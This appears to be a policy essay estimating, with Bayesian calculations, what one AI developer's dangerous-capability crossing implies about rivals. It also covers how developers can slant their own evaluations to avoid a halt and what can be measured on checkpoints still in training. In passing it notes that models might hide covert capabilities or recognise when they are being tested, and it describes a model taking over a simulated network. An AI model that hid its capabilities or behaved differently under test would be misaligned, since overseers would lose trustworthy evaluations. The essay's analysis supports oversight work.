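Suppose a regulator thinks an untested run has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and then another company's model, trained with the same amount of compute, crosses the threshold. In a simple calculation with plausible inputs, the crossing should raise that probability to between 56% and 80%, with 67% as a middle value. Most corrections a careful regulator would then make lower the estimate. The inputs below are all illustrative, so the calculation is more useful for finding which inputs matter than for judging any particular company.

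### Bayes' rule and a two-part model

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 10% is odds of 1/9. If A is the run whose model crossed and B is the untested run, then

odds that B is dangerous after the crossing = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that A would cross if B is dangerous, divided by the probability that A would cross if B is not. If A is twice as likely to cross when B is dangerous, A's crossing raises even odds that B is dangerous to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If A is equally likely to cross either way, the odds don't change.

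Finding the ratio requires some account of why A and B would tend to cross together. Ruan and colleagues found that ability rises with the logarithm of compute, with an efficiency that differs between model families. A simplified version of that result is

a run is dangerous if log₁₀(training compute) + e > T

Here e is how far the run's efficiency deviates from a typical run's, measured in powers of ten of compute. A run with e = 0.3 does as well as a typical run with twice the compute. T is the level at which the danger appears, which is the same for every run but not known exactly. We assume that T and e are both normally distributed, and that one company's e is independent of another's.

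A's crossing is then informative about B only through T. If the regulator already knew T exactly, the crossing would show that A was efficient enough to reach it and nothing about how efficient B is. If all companies were equally efficient, on the other hand, B would be dangerous whenever A was, given the same compute. The correlation shows where a case lies between these extremes:

correlation = variance of T ÷ (variance of T + variance of e)

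The numerator is the uncertainty the two runs share, and the denominator is the total uncertainty about how far either run is above or below T.

### From one half to two thirds

When the correlation is 0.5 and the prior (the probability before the crossing) is one half, counting gives the answer. The uncertainty about T is then as large as the scatter in efficiency, so T, A's level and B's level behave like three random draws from the same bell curve. All six possible orders are equally likely. A is above T in three of them, and B is also above T in two of those three, so the crossing raises the probability that B is dangerous from 1/2 to 2/3.

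Meyer (2009), in *The Bivariate Normal Copula*, gives the formula for other correlations, which goes back to Stieltjes in 1889. If each run has an even chance, the probability that both are dangerous is 1/4 + arcsin(correlation)/2π. Dividing by the one-half probability that A is dangerous gives

probability that B is dangerous = 1/2 + arcsin(correlation)/π

With a correlation of 0.5, the arcsine is π/6 and the result is again 2/3.

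If the prior is not one half, the answer has no such simple form, but Meyer proves bounds that anyone can check using standard normal probabilities. For a prior of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, the bounds are 31% and 34%, and numerical integration gives 32%. The table shows the probability that B is dangerous after the crossing when both runs use the same compute.

| Prior | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
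|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 67% | 80% |
| 10% | 17% | 32% | 56% |
| 1% | 3% | 13% | 38% |

A surprising crossing is stronger evidence than an expected one. At a correlation of 0.5, the likelihood ratio is 2 when the prior is 50%, about 4 when it is 10%, and about 15 when it is 1%. But the bottom row shows that one crossing rarely makes an unlikely danger probable.

That second result depends partly on the normal curve, which makes extreme outcomes at different companies nearly independent as they get rarer. Banks used the same mathematics to value bundles of loans before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. If one unforeseen advance could push every company over the threshold together, the model underestimates the probability of dangers that seemed remote.

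Geneticists use the same kind of model to estimate how one person's illness changes a relative's risk. In their model, a person develops a disease when an unobserved sum of risk factors passes a threshold, and relatives' sums are correlated because they share genes. *Comparison of Family History and SNPs for Predicting Risk of Complex Disease* (Do, Hinds and colleagues, 2012) found that family history is most useful for common, highly heritable conditions such as coronary artery disease. It is much less useful for rarer ones such as Crohn's disease, because most people have no affected relatives, and knowing this changes their estimated risk very little. Similarly, with a prior of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, learning that A is not dangerous lowers the probability that B is dangerous only to 7.5%. Geneticists can estimate their correlations from many families, but the public record of AI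 crossings contains about two episodes.

### Where the correlation comes from

After allowing for compute, date and developer, Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap in efficiency between models at the 10th and 90th percentiles, or 1.61 powers of ten. Those percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart in a normal distribution, so the standard deviation of e is about 0.63, or a factor of 4.3 in compute. For hard mathematics the gap was 186-fold, which gives a standard deviation of 0.89. The scatter in a narrow dangerous skill could be just as wide.

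The scatter in general ability is probably smaller at the frontier, since special-purpose models and errors in estimated compute inflate the 41-fold figure. Ho and colleagues found in late 2025 that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another on their original scale. They estimate that capability rises by 0.168 units for each increase of one in the natural logarithm of compute. A gap of 0.2 units therefore corresponds to a factor of e^(0.2/0.168), or about 3.3, in effective compute. Their slopes for three generations of Llama models range from 0.12 to 0.20, which would put the factor between 2.7 and 5.3.

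That range understates the scatter among frontier runs, because a list of the ten best leaves out every large run that turned out badly. The range also mixes differences in efficiency with differences in compute. A standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of two, seems a reasonable guess for flagship runs at leading companies.

The uncertainty about T is harder to estimate, but forecasts of when the frontier will reach the threshold can help. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency has improved two- to sixfold. Together they multiply effective compute by 10 to 30 a year, or 1 to 1.5 powers of ten. A standard deviation of 0.63 in T therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly five to eight months in the date. When progress is faster, the same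 number of months represents more uncertainty about T.

| Standard deviation of e | Standard deviation of T | Correlation | Probability for B, from a prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 56% |
| 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 80% |

When compute is equal, only the ratio of the two standard deviations matters. If the leading companies are about equally efficient but nobody knows where the danger starts, one crossing is strong evidence about the others. The evidence weakens as researchers learn where the danger starts, because they then learn less about T from a crossing.

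The model also assumes that two companies' efficiencies are independent. Companies that hire each other's staff or train on each other's outputs have more similar efficiencies than this assumption implies, which raises the correlation for those pairs. Filtering biological text out of the training data lowers the correlation for a biology threshold, because it gives a run a very low e that its developer knows about in advance.

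The corrections below all start from a correlation of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.63 for both e and T.

### The first company to cross is probably an efficient one

The basic calculation already allows for some luck. If A had a 50% prior probability of crossing, its expected efficiency given that it crossed is about 2.3 times that of a typical run. But the calculation assumes the regulator chose run A in advance. In practice, regulators hear about whichever company crosses first, and that company probably has the most capable model of several.

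Suppose the regulator learns only that A, the best of three equal-compute runs, has crossed the danger threshold. With a 50% prior for each run and a correlation of 0.5 between runs, the number of dangerous runs was equally likely to be zero, one, two or three. The crossing rules out zero, leaving an average of two. One of those is A, so on average one of the other two is dangerous, and each still has a 50% chance. A's crossing raises a rival's probability, but learning that the rival was not the best of the three lowers it by the same amount. With a 10% prior, the rival's probability rises to 19%, compared with 32% if the regulator did not know that A was the best.

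This full correction is sometimes too large. A company may cross first because it finished training a month earlier or tests more often, and neither would mean that its model is the best. Starting from an even prior, the probability should then be somewhere between 50% and 67%.

How far A's model passed the threshold also matters. If it only just reached it, the probability that B's run is dangerous is 50%, again no higher than the prior. The probability is 58% if A had twice the effective compute it needed to cross, and 74% if it had ten times as much. A developer that tests frequently will tend to catch its model just after it crosses, so its announcement is weaker evidence about rivals than one from a developer that tests only finished models. If developers published their scores along with the finding, others could judge the margin.

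### Rivals with less compute

If B has a third of A's compute (0.48 orders of magnitude less) and A's prior is 50%, B's prior is 30%, and A's crossing raises B's probability to 44%. If B has a tenth of A's compute, A's crossing raises B's probability from 13% to 21%.

Many developers outside the leading companies have about a tenth of the leaders' compute. Epoch AI doubts that such companies can make up the whole difference through their own research or by copying, because the leaders also learn from them and can run more experiments. But if distillation has the same effect as tripling B's compute, B is in nearly the same position as a company with a third of the leaders' compute, and the estimate returns to about 44%.

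A regulator that doesn't know a rival's compute can start from how far behind its models usually are. Chinese companies lag by about seven months on average, though Epoch AI finds that the lag has ranged from four to 14. With effective compute growing 10 to 30 times a year, a seven-month lag means having less effective compute by a factor of four to seven. This gap already includes any difference in efficiency, so the regulator should not also adjust for smaller training runs.

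These figures leave out anything that B's developer does in response to A's crossing.

### False alarms

A crossing is a finding about A, and the finding may be wrong. Suppose A's test flags 90% of dangerous models but also 20% of harmless ones. From an even prior, a flag means that A is dangerous with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. B is dangerous with probability 67% if A is and 33% if A is not, so the overall figure is

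0.82 × 67% + 0.18 × 33% = 61%

The loss is larger when danger was thought unlikely. With a prior of 10%, only a third of flags are correct, and the probability that B is dangerous is 16%, half of what it would be if the crossing were certain.

Precautionary findings need a bigger correction. Suppose a developer would make the declaration "we cannot rule out danger" for 95% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones. That declaration would raise the probability that the untested run is dangerous from 50% to only 54%, or from 10% to 11%.

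A high score on a written biology test could be a false alarm. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions, according to METR (2026), but those questions didn't measure hands-on work. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research group, recruited 153 novices and randomly assigned them to use either AI models or only the internet for eight weeks of laboratory tasks. The full workflow modelled the steps needed to build a virus, and 5.2% of the AI group completed it, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. Only four or five people in each group finished, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, the result suggests that a high score on the written test didn't establish that a model of that generation could take a novice through the whole process.

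When several companies use the same written test, its errors affect all their results. If a second company's model crosses the threshold on that test, the result confirms that the model is about as knowledgeable as the first company's, but it is only weak evidence that either model is dangerous.

Tests can also miss a real crossing. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, treat test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. In their model there are no false alarms, and if the tests are equally sensitive at every level,

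probability of detecting a crossing = 1 − e^(−k × margin)

where k is the sensitivity and the margin is how far the model is past the threshold. If k is 2 per power of ten, testers would catch a model with twice the effective compute it needed only 45% of the time, and one with ten times as much 86% of the time. This partly offsets the correction for false alarms. A model that insensitive tests have caught is probably well past the threshold, which makes it likelier that its rivals have passed it too.

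### Rivals' silence and negative tests

By the time A crosses, other companies may have tested models of similar scale and found nothing. Those results are evidence about B because they suggest that T is high and that A was exceptional. The earlier argument about random orders gives a simple rule for an even prior and a correlation of 0.5. If c of n tested runs with equal compute are dangerous, the probability for the next run is

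(c + 1) / (n + 2)

One crossing alone gives a probability of 2/3, and two crossings with no negative tests give 3/4. One crossing and one negative test give 2/4, and one crossing and three negative tests give 2/6. The rule assumes that the negative results are correct, but a company has an interest in finding that its own model is below the threshold.

A developer's silence about test results is weaker evidence of safety than a negative test, and how much weaker depends on how often the developer tests and publishes. Suppose B's developer usually does both, so that it would be silent 50% of the time if B were dangerous and 95% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio for silence is then 0.50/0.95, or 0.53, which lowers the probability that B is dangerous from 67% to 51%. For a developer that almost never publishes, the two figures might be 95% and 99%, and silence would lower the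 probability by only about a point.

The absence of a declaration from another developer also becomes more informative over time. Comparable declarations have usually come two to eleven weeks after the first, so a week without one after A's announcement should hardly change the estimate, but six months without one from a company that normally reports its results should change it a good deal.

### Several rivals at once

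A regulator deciding on a broad halt may care whether any rival has a dangerous model. *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) gives the three-variable version of the arcsine formula, which covers A and two rivals. From an even prior,

probability that at least one of the two rivals is dangerous = 3/4 + arcsin(correlation)/2π

Suppose one developer's model crosses the threshold and two rivals each have an untested run. If each run had a 50% prior probability of being dangerous, and capabilities have a correlation of 0.5 across developers, the crossing raises that probability to 67% for each rival's run. The probability that at least one of the two is dangerous is 83%. With a 10% prior, these figures are 32% and 49%. With five rivals and a 50% prior, the probability that at least one run is dangerous is 95%.

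These probabilities are lower than they would be if the rivals were independent once A had crossed. With two independent rivals at 67% each, the chance that at least one is dangerous would be 89% rather than 83%. The runs share the same T, so if T is too high for one rival, it is probably too high for the other. If A was the best of the whole group, the chance falls from 83% to 67%.

A high probability that somebody has a dangerous model is a good reason to test everyone quickly, but it doesn't show which company has it. If five rivals each had a 67% chance of having a dangerous model, on average one or two of them would not have one.

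### Are the starting probabilities arbitrary?

The answer depends on the prior, so a regulator could influence it by choosing a convenient one. At a correlation of 0.5, a regulator who starts at 1% ends at 13%, and one who starts at 50% ends at 67%. The crossing narrows the gap between their odds from a factor of 99 to about 14, but they could still disagree about a halt.

However, once a regulator has stated a middle value and a spread for T, along with the scatter in efficiency, the model determines the prior for every run at every level of compute. Giving a rival with a third of the leader's compute the same prior as the leader would contradict those assumptions. A regulator can also write its estimates down before any crossing, which makes them harder to adjust later to suit a particular company.

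Surveys are another way to set a prior. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimated 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. A regulator could similarly ask for the probability that B is dangerous, and for the probability that B is dangerous if A crosses the threshold. The regulator could then calculate a likelihood ratio from the two answers without assuming bell curves.

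Forecasters who disagree at first can also converge when they see the same evidence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the range of forecasts of biological risk narrowed notably after respondents saw the results of the Active Site trial and one another's forecasts. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because forecasters may just be copying each other. Generalists had predicted the trial's results better than specialists in biosecurity and virology, so a panel of only specialists may not be the best source of a prior.

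The last table changes one input at a time. Its columns give the updated probability that B is dangerous after the crossing, starting from a prior probability of 50% or 10% that a run with A's compute is dangerous.

| Change to the basic case | From 50% | From 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 32% |
| Correlation of 0.8 | 80% | 56% |
| Correlation of 0.2 | 56% | 17% |
| A is the best of three runs, including B | 50% | 19% |
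| A only just reached the threshold | 50% | 23% |
| B has a third of A's compute | 44% | 15% |
| B has a tenth of A's compute | 21% | 4% |
| A's test flags 20% of harmless models and misses 10% of dangerous ones | 61% | 16% |
| A's finding is precautionary | 54% | 11% |
| Another company's reliable test is negative | 50% | 25% |
| B's developer usually publishes but is silent | 51% | 20% |

A tenfold difference in compute changes the answer most, followed by the choice of prior. The correlation and false alarms matter more when the prior is low. A regulator that had to guess everything in the table could defend almost any figure from 5% to 80%.

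Several corrections can apply together. Suppose A is the best of three leading runs, its test makes errors at the rates in the table, and B is a fourth run with a third of their compute. If each leading run had a 50% prior probability of being dangerous, A's crossing raises B's probability only from 30% to 35%. The increase is small because the regulator already thought it 75% likely that at least one of the three would be dangerous. If each leading run had a prior of 10%, B's probability doubles but stays low, rising from about 3.5% to 7%.

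Some of the most influential inputs are among the easiest to find out. B's developer knows how much compute it used, and A's developer knows how far its model exceeded the danger threshold. If both had to report those numbers to the regulator, the range of defensible answers would shrink considerably before anyone tested B.

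## Can a developer's own low test results be trusted when a halt depends on them?

A developer's own finding that its model is below a danger threshold deserves some weight, but much less than the same finding from a competent outsider. In the worked example below, an outsider's negative test lowers the probability that a run is dangerous from 67% to 20%. If there is a 30% chance that the developer slanted its test, its own negative result lowers that probability only to 46%. A developer can slant a test without lying, because testing a model involves many choices that are each defensible, and the prospect of a halt gives the developer a reason to make them all in favor of a low result.

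### What a halt does to the incentives

Companies normally gain from looking capable. DeepSeek, for example, rated its V4 model closer to the frontier than the US government's testers did. But a conditional halt gives a company near the threshold a reason to look weaker.

Suppose the leader's model has crossed the threshold, so the leader must stop for six months. The regulator has to decide whether to also stop a follower, whose model is similar in scale and has had no outside testing. In arbitrary units, a company that stops loses 2 in later revenue. If only the leader stops, it loses another 6 because the follower gains six months on it, and the follower gains 6.

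| Regulator's decision | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the leader only | −8 | +6 |
| Stop both | −2 | −2 |

The leader is 6 units better off if both stop, so it has a reason to say that the follower's model is just as dangerous. The follower is 8 units better off if only the leader stops, so it has a reason to deny this. Neither reason depends on what the follower's model can do, so if both companies simply followed their interests, each would always make the same claim and the regulator would learn nothing from either.

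After the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5, Anthropic tested rivals' models and reported that they had the same capability. The leader in this game has an incentive to say so whether or not it is true, but those models were on the market, so anyone could repeat the test. A follower's claim about an unreleased model is much harder to check.

A penalty for hiding a crossing can make telling the truth the better choice for the follower. This happens when the chance of discovery multiplied by the penalty is more than 8, the amount the follower would lose from a broad halt. If the chance of discovery is 80%, a penalty of just over 10 is enough, but if it is 10%, the penalty has to exceed 80.

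The scope of the halt also affects whether the leader declares a crossing. The leader loses 8 by declaring one if only it has to stop, and 2 if everyone does, so a broad halt weakens the incentive to hide a crossing but doesn't remove it. A broad halt could also tempt a struggling company to exaggerate its test results. A company that expected to lose 6 by falling another six months behind would lose only 2 if its own declaration stopped everyone.

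### How an accurate result can be misleadingly low

Weak elicitation is the simplest way to get a misleadingly low test result. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed techniques such as better prompts and giving a model tools. Most raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase. A developer that left out one such technique could therefore report that a model was below the danger threshold when it had several times the effective compute needed to cross it. Developers now use many of these techniques routinely, so the remaining gap is probably smaller. Outside testers don't always elicit better than developers. CAISI got higher mathematics scores from GLM-5.2 by using the prompt that Z.ai, its developer, recommended.

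A developer can also get a low result by testing an early version. A newer version of Mythos Preview, for example, took over UK AISI's simulated network twice as often as the version tested first. A company that published only the first result would be accurate about the version it tested but would understate the newer version's capability.

A developer can narrow the definition of a threshold without changing its models. Anthropic's trigger for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors. The Next Web reports that it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic's August risk report concluded that its models may give threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but a regulator told only that the threshold was not met would not know that the result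 might have been different under the old wording.

Companies also have room for choice when a threshold depends on what caused a change. Anthropic's threshold for AI research requires that AI could plausibly be responsible for the acceleration. METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of it, but this is contested. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. After allowing for that, he puts AI's share below 50%. A company could cite either estimate, depending on whether it wanted to declare that it had crossed such a threshold.

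Late testing is harder to criticise, because a developer that has not yet run a test can truthfully say that it has found no crossing. Risk reports also have a cut-off date. Anthropic's August report came out a month after the last events it covered. Effective compute usually grows 10 to 30 times a year, which is a factor of only 1.2 to 1.3 over a one-month delay but about 2 over three months.

Some low results would mislead the developer too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and might recognize tests more often than it thinks.

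Carmakers have a longer history with regulatory tests. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during one. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. That was fraud, and the company pleaded guilty. The British government road-tested 37 diesel models in 2016 and found no such software outside the Volkswagen group, but the newest generation still averaged about six times the laboratory limit. Most of the industry had fitted its cars to the test without illegal software. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the Volkswagen problem by driving ordinary cars carrying portable instruments, a check that has no equivalent for an unreleased model.

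### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The best-documented case of understatement at a leading AI company concerns Anthropic's research speed. The company's July 2026 safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

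The public version of Anthropic's August report put the company just below that line, stating that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less definite, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also stated that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

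A figure of 1.97 is below two, so the public statement accurately summarized that indicator, but it left out the uncertainty. If the standard error were 0.3, for example, the chance that the true factor exceeded two would be 46%. Anthropic believed its estimate leaned high, which would reduce that chance somewhat. Even so, a regulator deciding on a halt would treat "probably just under, possibly over" very differently from "not yet".

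The consequences for safety at the time seem to have been small. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticises the previous report. It cites research showing that it is hard to get calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic had given its staff, and argues that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully.

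Anthropic's redactions make METR's assessment of the acceleration hard to check. According to Bot Mutiny, they include estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR relayed, but did not endorse, Anthropic's reason that the details could speed up other developers. McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

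His argument is reasonable, since know-how does spread. Still, a regulator would need estimates of algorithmic progress to work out how efficiently Anthropic uses compute, and so what a crossing there implies about other companies' runs. Anthropic could have given a regulator these estimates in confidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company to see the rest.

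METR was not fully independent of the company either. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and midway through the review it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models. It acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an earlier review of another part of the August report, though it made no redactions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

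Other reports have fared better in review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR stated that, except where it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. However, no halt on other companies depended on any of these reports, so they show how companies behave when a low result benefits them less than it would under the rule in the game above.

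### How much a self-reported negative is worth

The previous section considered a test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. An honest tester using it would report a negative for 10% of dangerous models and 80% of harmless ones. A negative report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.80, or 0.125, and lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 67% to 20%.

Now suppose there is a probability s that the tester has slanted the test, by any of the means above, so that the result is negative whatever the model can do. Then

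probability of a negative if the model is dangerous = s + (1 − s) × 0.10

probability of a negative if the model is harmless = s + (1 − s) × 0.80

The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. The table's two starting points are the previous section's estimates, obtained by updating priors of 50% and 10% after another company's model crossed the threshold.

| Probability that the tester slanted the test | Likelihood ratio | Estimate starting at 67% | Estimate starting at 32% |
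|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.13 | 20% | 6% |
| 10% | 0.23 | 32% | 10% |
| 30% | 0.43 | 46% | 17% |
| 50% | 0.61 | 55% | 22% |
| 100% | 1 | 67% | 32% |

Even a slight suspicion that a developer slanted its test weakens a negative result. An honest test misses only 10% of dangerous models, so a 10% chance of slanting nearly doubles the share missed, to 19%. At a 30% chance, the negative result is only slightly stronger evidence than silence from a developer that usually publishes, and that silence lowered the estimate from 67% to 51%.

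More tests by the same developer hardly help. If there is a 30% chance that the developer slants all its results, a second negative from it would lower the estimate only from 46% to 45%. If an outsider ran the second test independently and it was also negative, the estimate would fall from 20% to 3%.

When a developer reports that its own model is dangerous, the result is as strong as evidence from an unbiased test, because a slanted test never produces a positive. The likelihood ratio for a positive is 0.90/0.20, or 4.5, for any chance s below 100% that the test is slanted, and it raises the estimate from 67% to 90%. A regulator should therefore treat a developer's positive and negative findings about its own model differently. A positive is weaker evidence if it comes from a struggling company that would gain from a halt for everyone.

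Poor testing can erase an outsider's advantage over the developer. If limited access caused an outsider to miss 30% of dangerous models instead of 10%, a negative result would lower the estimate only to 43%, about the same as a negative result from the developer if there were a 30% chance that the developer had slanted it.

Specific questions may be an easier way to make a developer's results more credible. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR gave it a checklist of assurances. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading. If a checklist asks which version the company tested and how hard it tried, the company can't hide a weakness behind accurate but incomplete statements and must either disclose it or take the greater risk of lying.

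### What pushes companies towards candour

Investors pay for capability, and securities law punishes companies that mislead them. A company selling shares has a strong reason to disclose bad news, because investors can sue over a material omission. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during METR's assessment. Anthropic's filing warned that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

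That was 88 days after the August report and five days after METR's findings came out, so securities law may not have prompted it. Part of the delay reflects real progress since mid-July. But if a halt had depended on the threshold, a cautious reading of the private August figures could have triggered it almost three months sooner.

Laws aimed at AI companies are weaker. California's 2025 law on frontier models forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much within an hour. By the logic of the game, such a penalty deters very little unless getting caught also has other consequences, such as lawsuits or lost government contracts.

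The same law protects employees who assess these risks if they report a serious danger. Whistleblowers could expose a company that denied having a powerful model, because many people would know about it. In informal polls on Slack in October, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence of acceleration, but they show that many people inside the company knew about the model. A whistleblower would find it harder to prove that the company should have tested a model sooner or tried harder to elicit its abilities. Employees who own shares would also lose money from a halt.

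Companies sometimes publish unwelcome findings about themselves. OpenAI declared that Astra was Critical. Axios reported that Anthropic, in the August report, raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose, but adds that this assumes the company did not silently leave out the worst of it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has power over the company's board, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but had not done so when The Next Web covered the August one.

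Once a model is on sale, customers and public benchmarks are probably the strongest check on a developer's own test results. A company cannot easily advertise its model as the best programmer on the market while persuading a regulator that the model has little skill at hacking, because models' software and hacking scores in CAISI's tests rise closely together. Outsiders can also test the model within days.

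This check is largely absent before release. A company can keep using its best model internally while the public sees only older ones. Mowshowitz points out that anyone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old pace. He thinks the scores of recent unreleased models made that argument untenable, but outsiders got those scores only because Anthropic gave METR access.

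## What can be measured on a run that is still in training?

A regulator need not rely on a rival's result for long, because evaluators can measure the untested run itself. Getting compute records and pretraining loss takes a day or two, getting benchmark scores takes a few days, and fully testing a dangerous cyber capability takes about a month. The quicker measurements mostly show general ability and the slower ones are more directly relevant to the trigger, but none can show what the rest of the training will add.

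### Compute records and pretraining loss

A developer can report the compute a run has used so far almost immediately from its own records. It should also report the planned total and the compute used to train any stronger model whose answers went into the training data. Compute is worth asking for first because a tenfold difference in it changed the estimate in the earlier calculation more than any other input did.

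A list of data sources can show whether the developer removed biological texts or built thousands of computer networks for the model to practice hacking. Neither the list nor the total compute used shows how efficiently the developer trains, and an inspector would need the hardware logs to check either one.

Measuring the model's loss on a test text partly fills that gap. A model with one trillion parameters performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads, so a text of ten million tokens takes 2 × 10^19 operations. A hundred modern chips could do that in under ten minutes. Most of the day or two would be spent getting the text to the model without letting the developer train on it. If everyone uses the same text and corrects for differences between tokenizers, the result measures how good the pretraining has been so far, but not the effect of post-training.

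### Benchmark scores of a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters saved partway through training. Evaluators can run automated benchmarks on it in hours or days. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls such tests "scalable evaluations" and gives each an "indicative threshold", a preset score at which the model may have reached the trigger. Experts then check the finding with slower "deep dives". METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, also starts with low-cost tests.

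A high score from a checkpoint tends to be more conclusive than a low one, because the finished model will very probably do at least as well, while a low score may only mean that training has a long way to go. In most other evaluations, low scores are more conclusive, as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges.

### Why a checkpoint can test low and the finished model high

Unfinished pretraining is the smaller part of the problem. A run halfway through pretraining has used half its pretraining compute. Its loss may look worse than that suggests, because developers usually make smaller updates to the parameters near the end of the run, which improves the loss, and many save their best data for that stage.

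Post-training can add far more. The gain from GPT-4o to o1 equaled about a year of the field's usual progress, or at least a tenfold increase in effective compute.

On a long task, a small improvement at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing the whole task. Taking over UK AISI's simulated corporate network requires 32 steps. If a model had to succeed at every step and the steps were independent, a checkpoint with an 80% success rate per step would complete the attack less than once in a thousand attempts. At 95% per step it would succeed 19% of the time, and at 98% about half the time. Testers who counted only complete attacks would see no successes for most of the run and then a sudden jump. Counting completed steps, as UK AISI also does, gives an earlier warning.

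### A short, standard post-training

Evaluators could recover some of the missing capability by giving a copy of the checkpoint a short, fixed course of post-training, perhaps fine-tuning on worked examples followed by reinforcement learning on coding problems and practice networks. One to two weeks seems realistic if the recipe and practice tasks are ready beforehand. The closest precedent is from August 2026, when OpenAI did smaller-scale training and tests while its largest reinforcement learning run was on hold, although it was mainly checking the model's behaviour and OpenAI's safeguards.

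The result would still understate the finished model's capabilities, since the developer's own post-training would be longer and probably better. Evaluators could estimate the gap by applying the same short post-training to the pretrained network behind the model that crossed. Suppose that network then scores 40% on a cyber benchmark, and the finished model scored 70%. If the untested run's checkpoint also scores 40% after the same post-training, its finished model could plausibly reach 70% too. If it scores 10%, its developer would need much stronger post-training than its rival to reach 70%. This comparison is fairer than one between a raw checkpoint and a finished product, but it fails if the untested run's developer has a method that its rival lacks.

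The short course is training and makes the copy more dangerous, so a halt would have to exempt the course and require tight security around it.

### A full hazard evaluation

In a full evaluation, testers try to get as much out of the model as an attacker could. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, they use the highest-capability settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI still treats any single result as a lower bound, because better ways of using the model may appear later.

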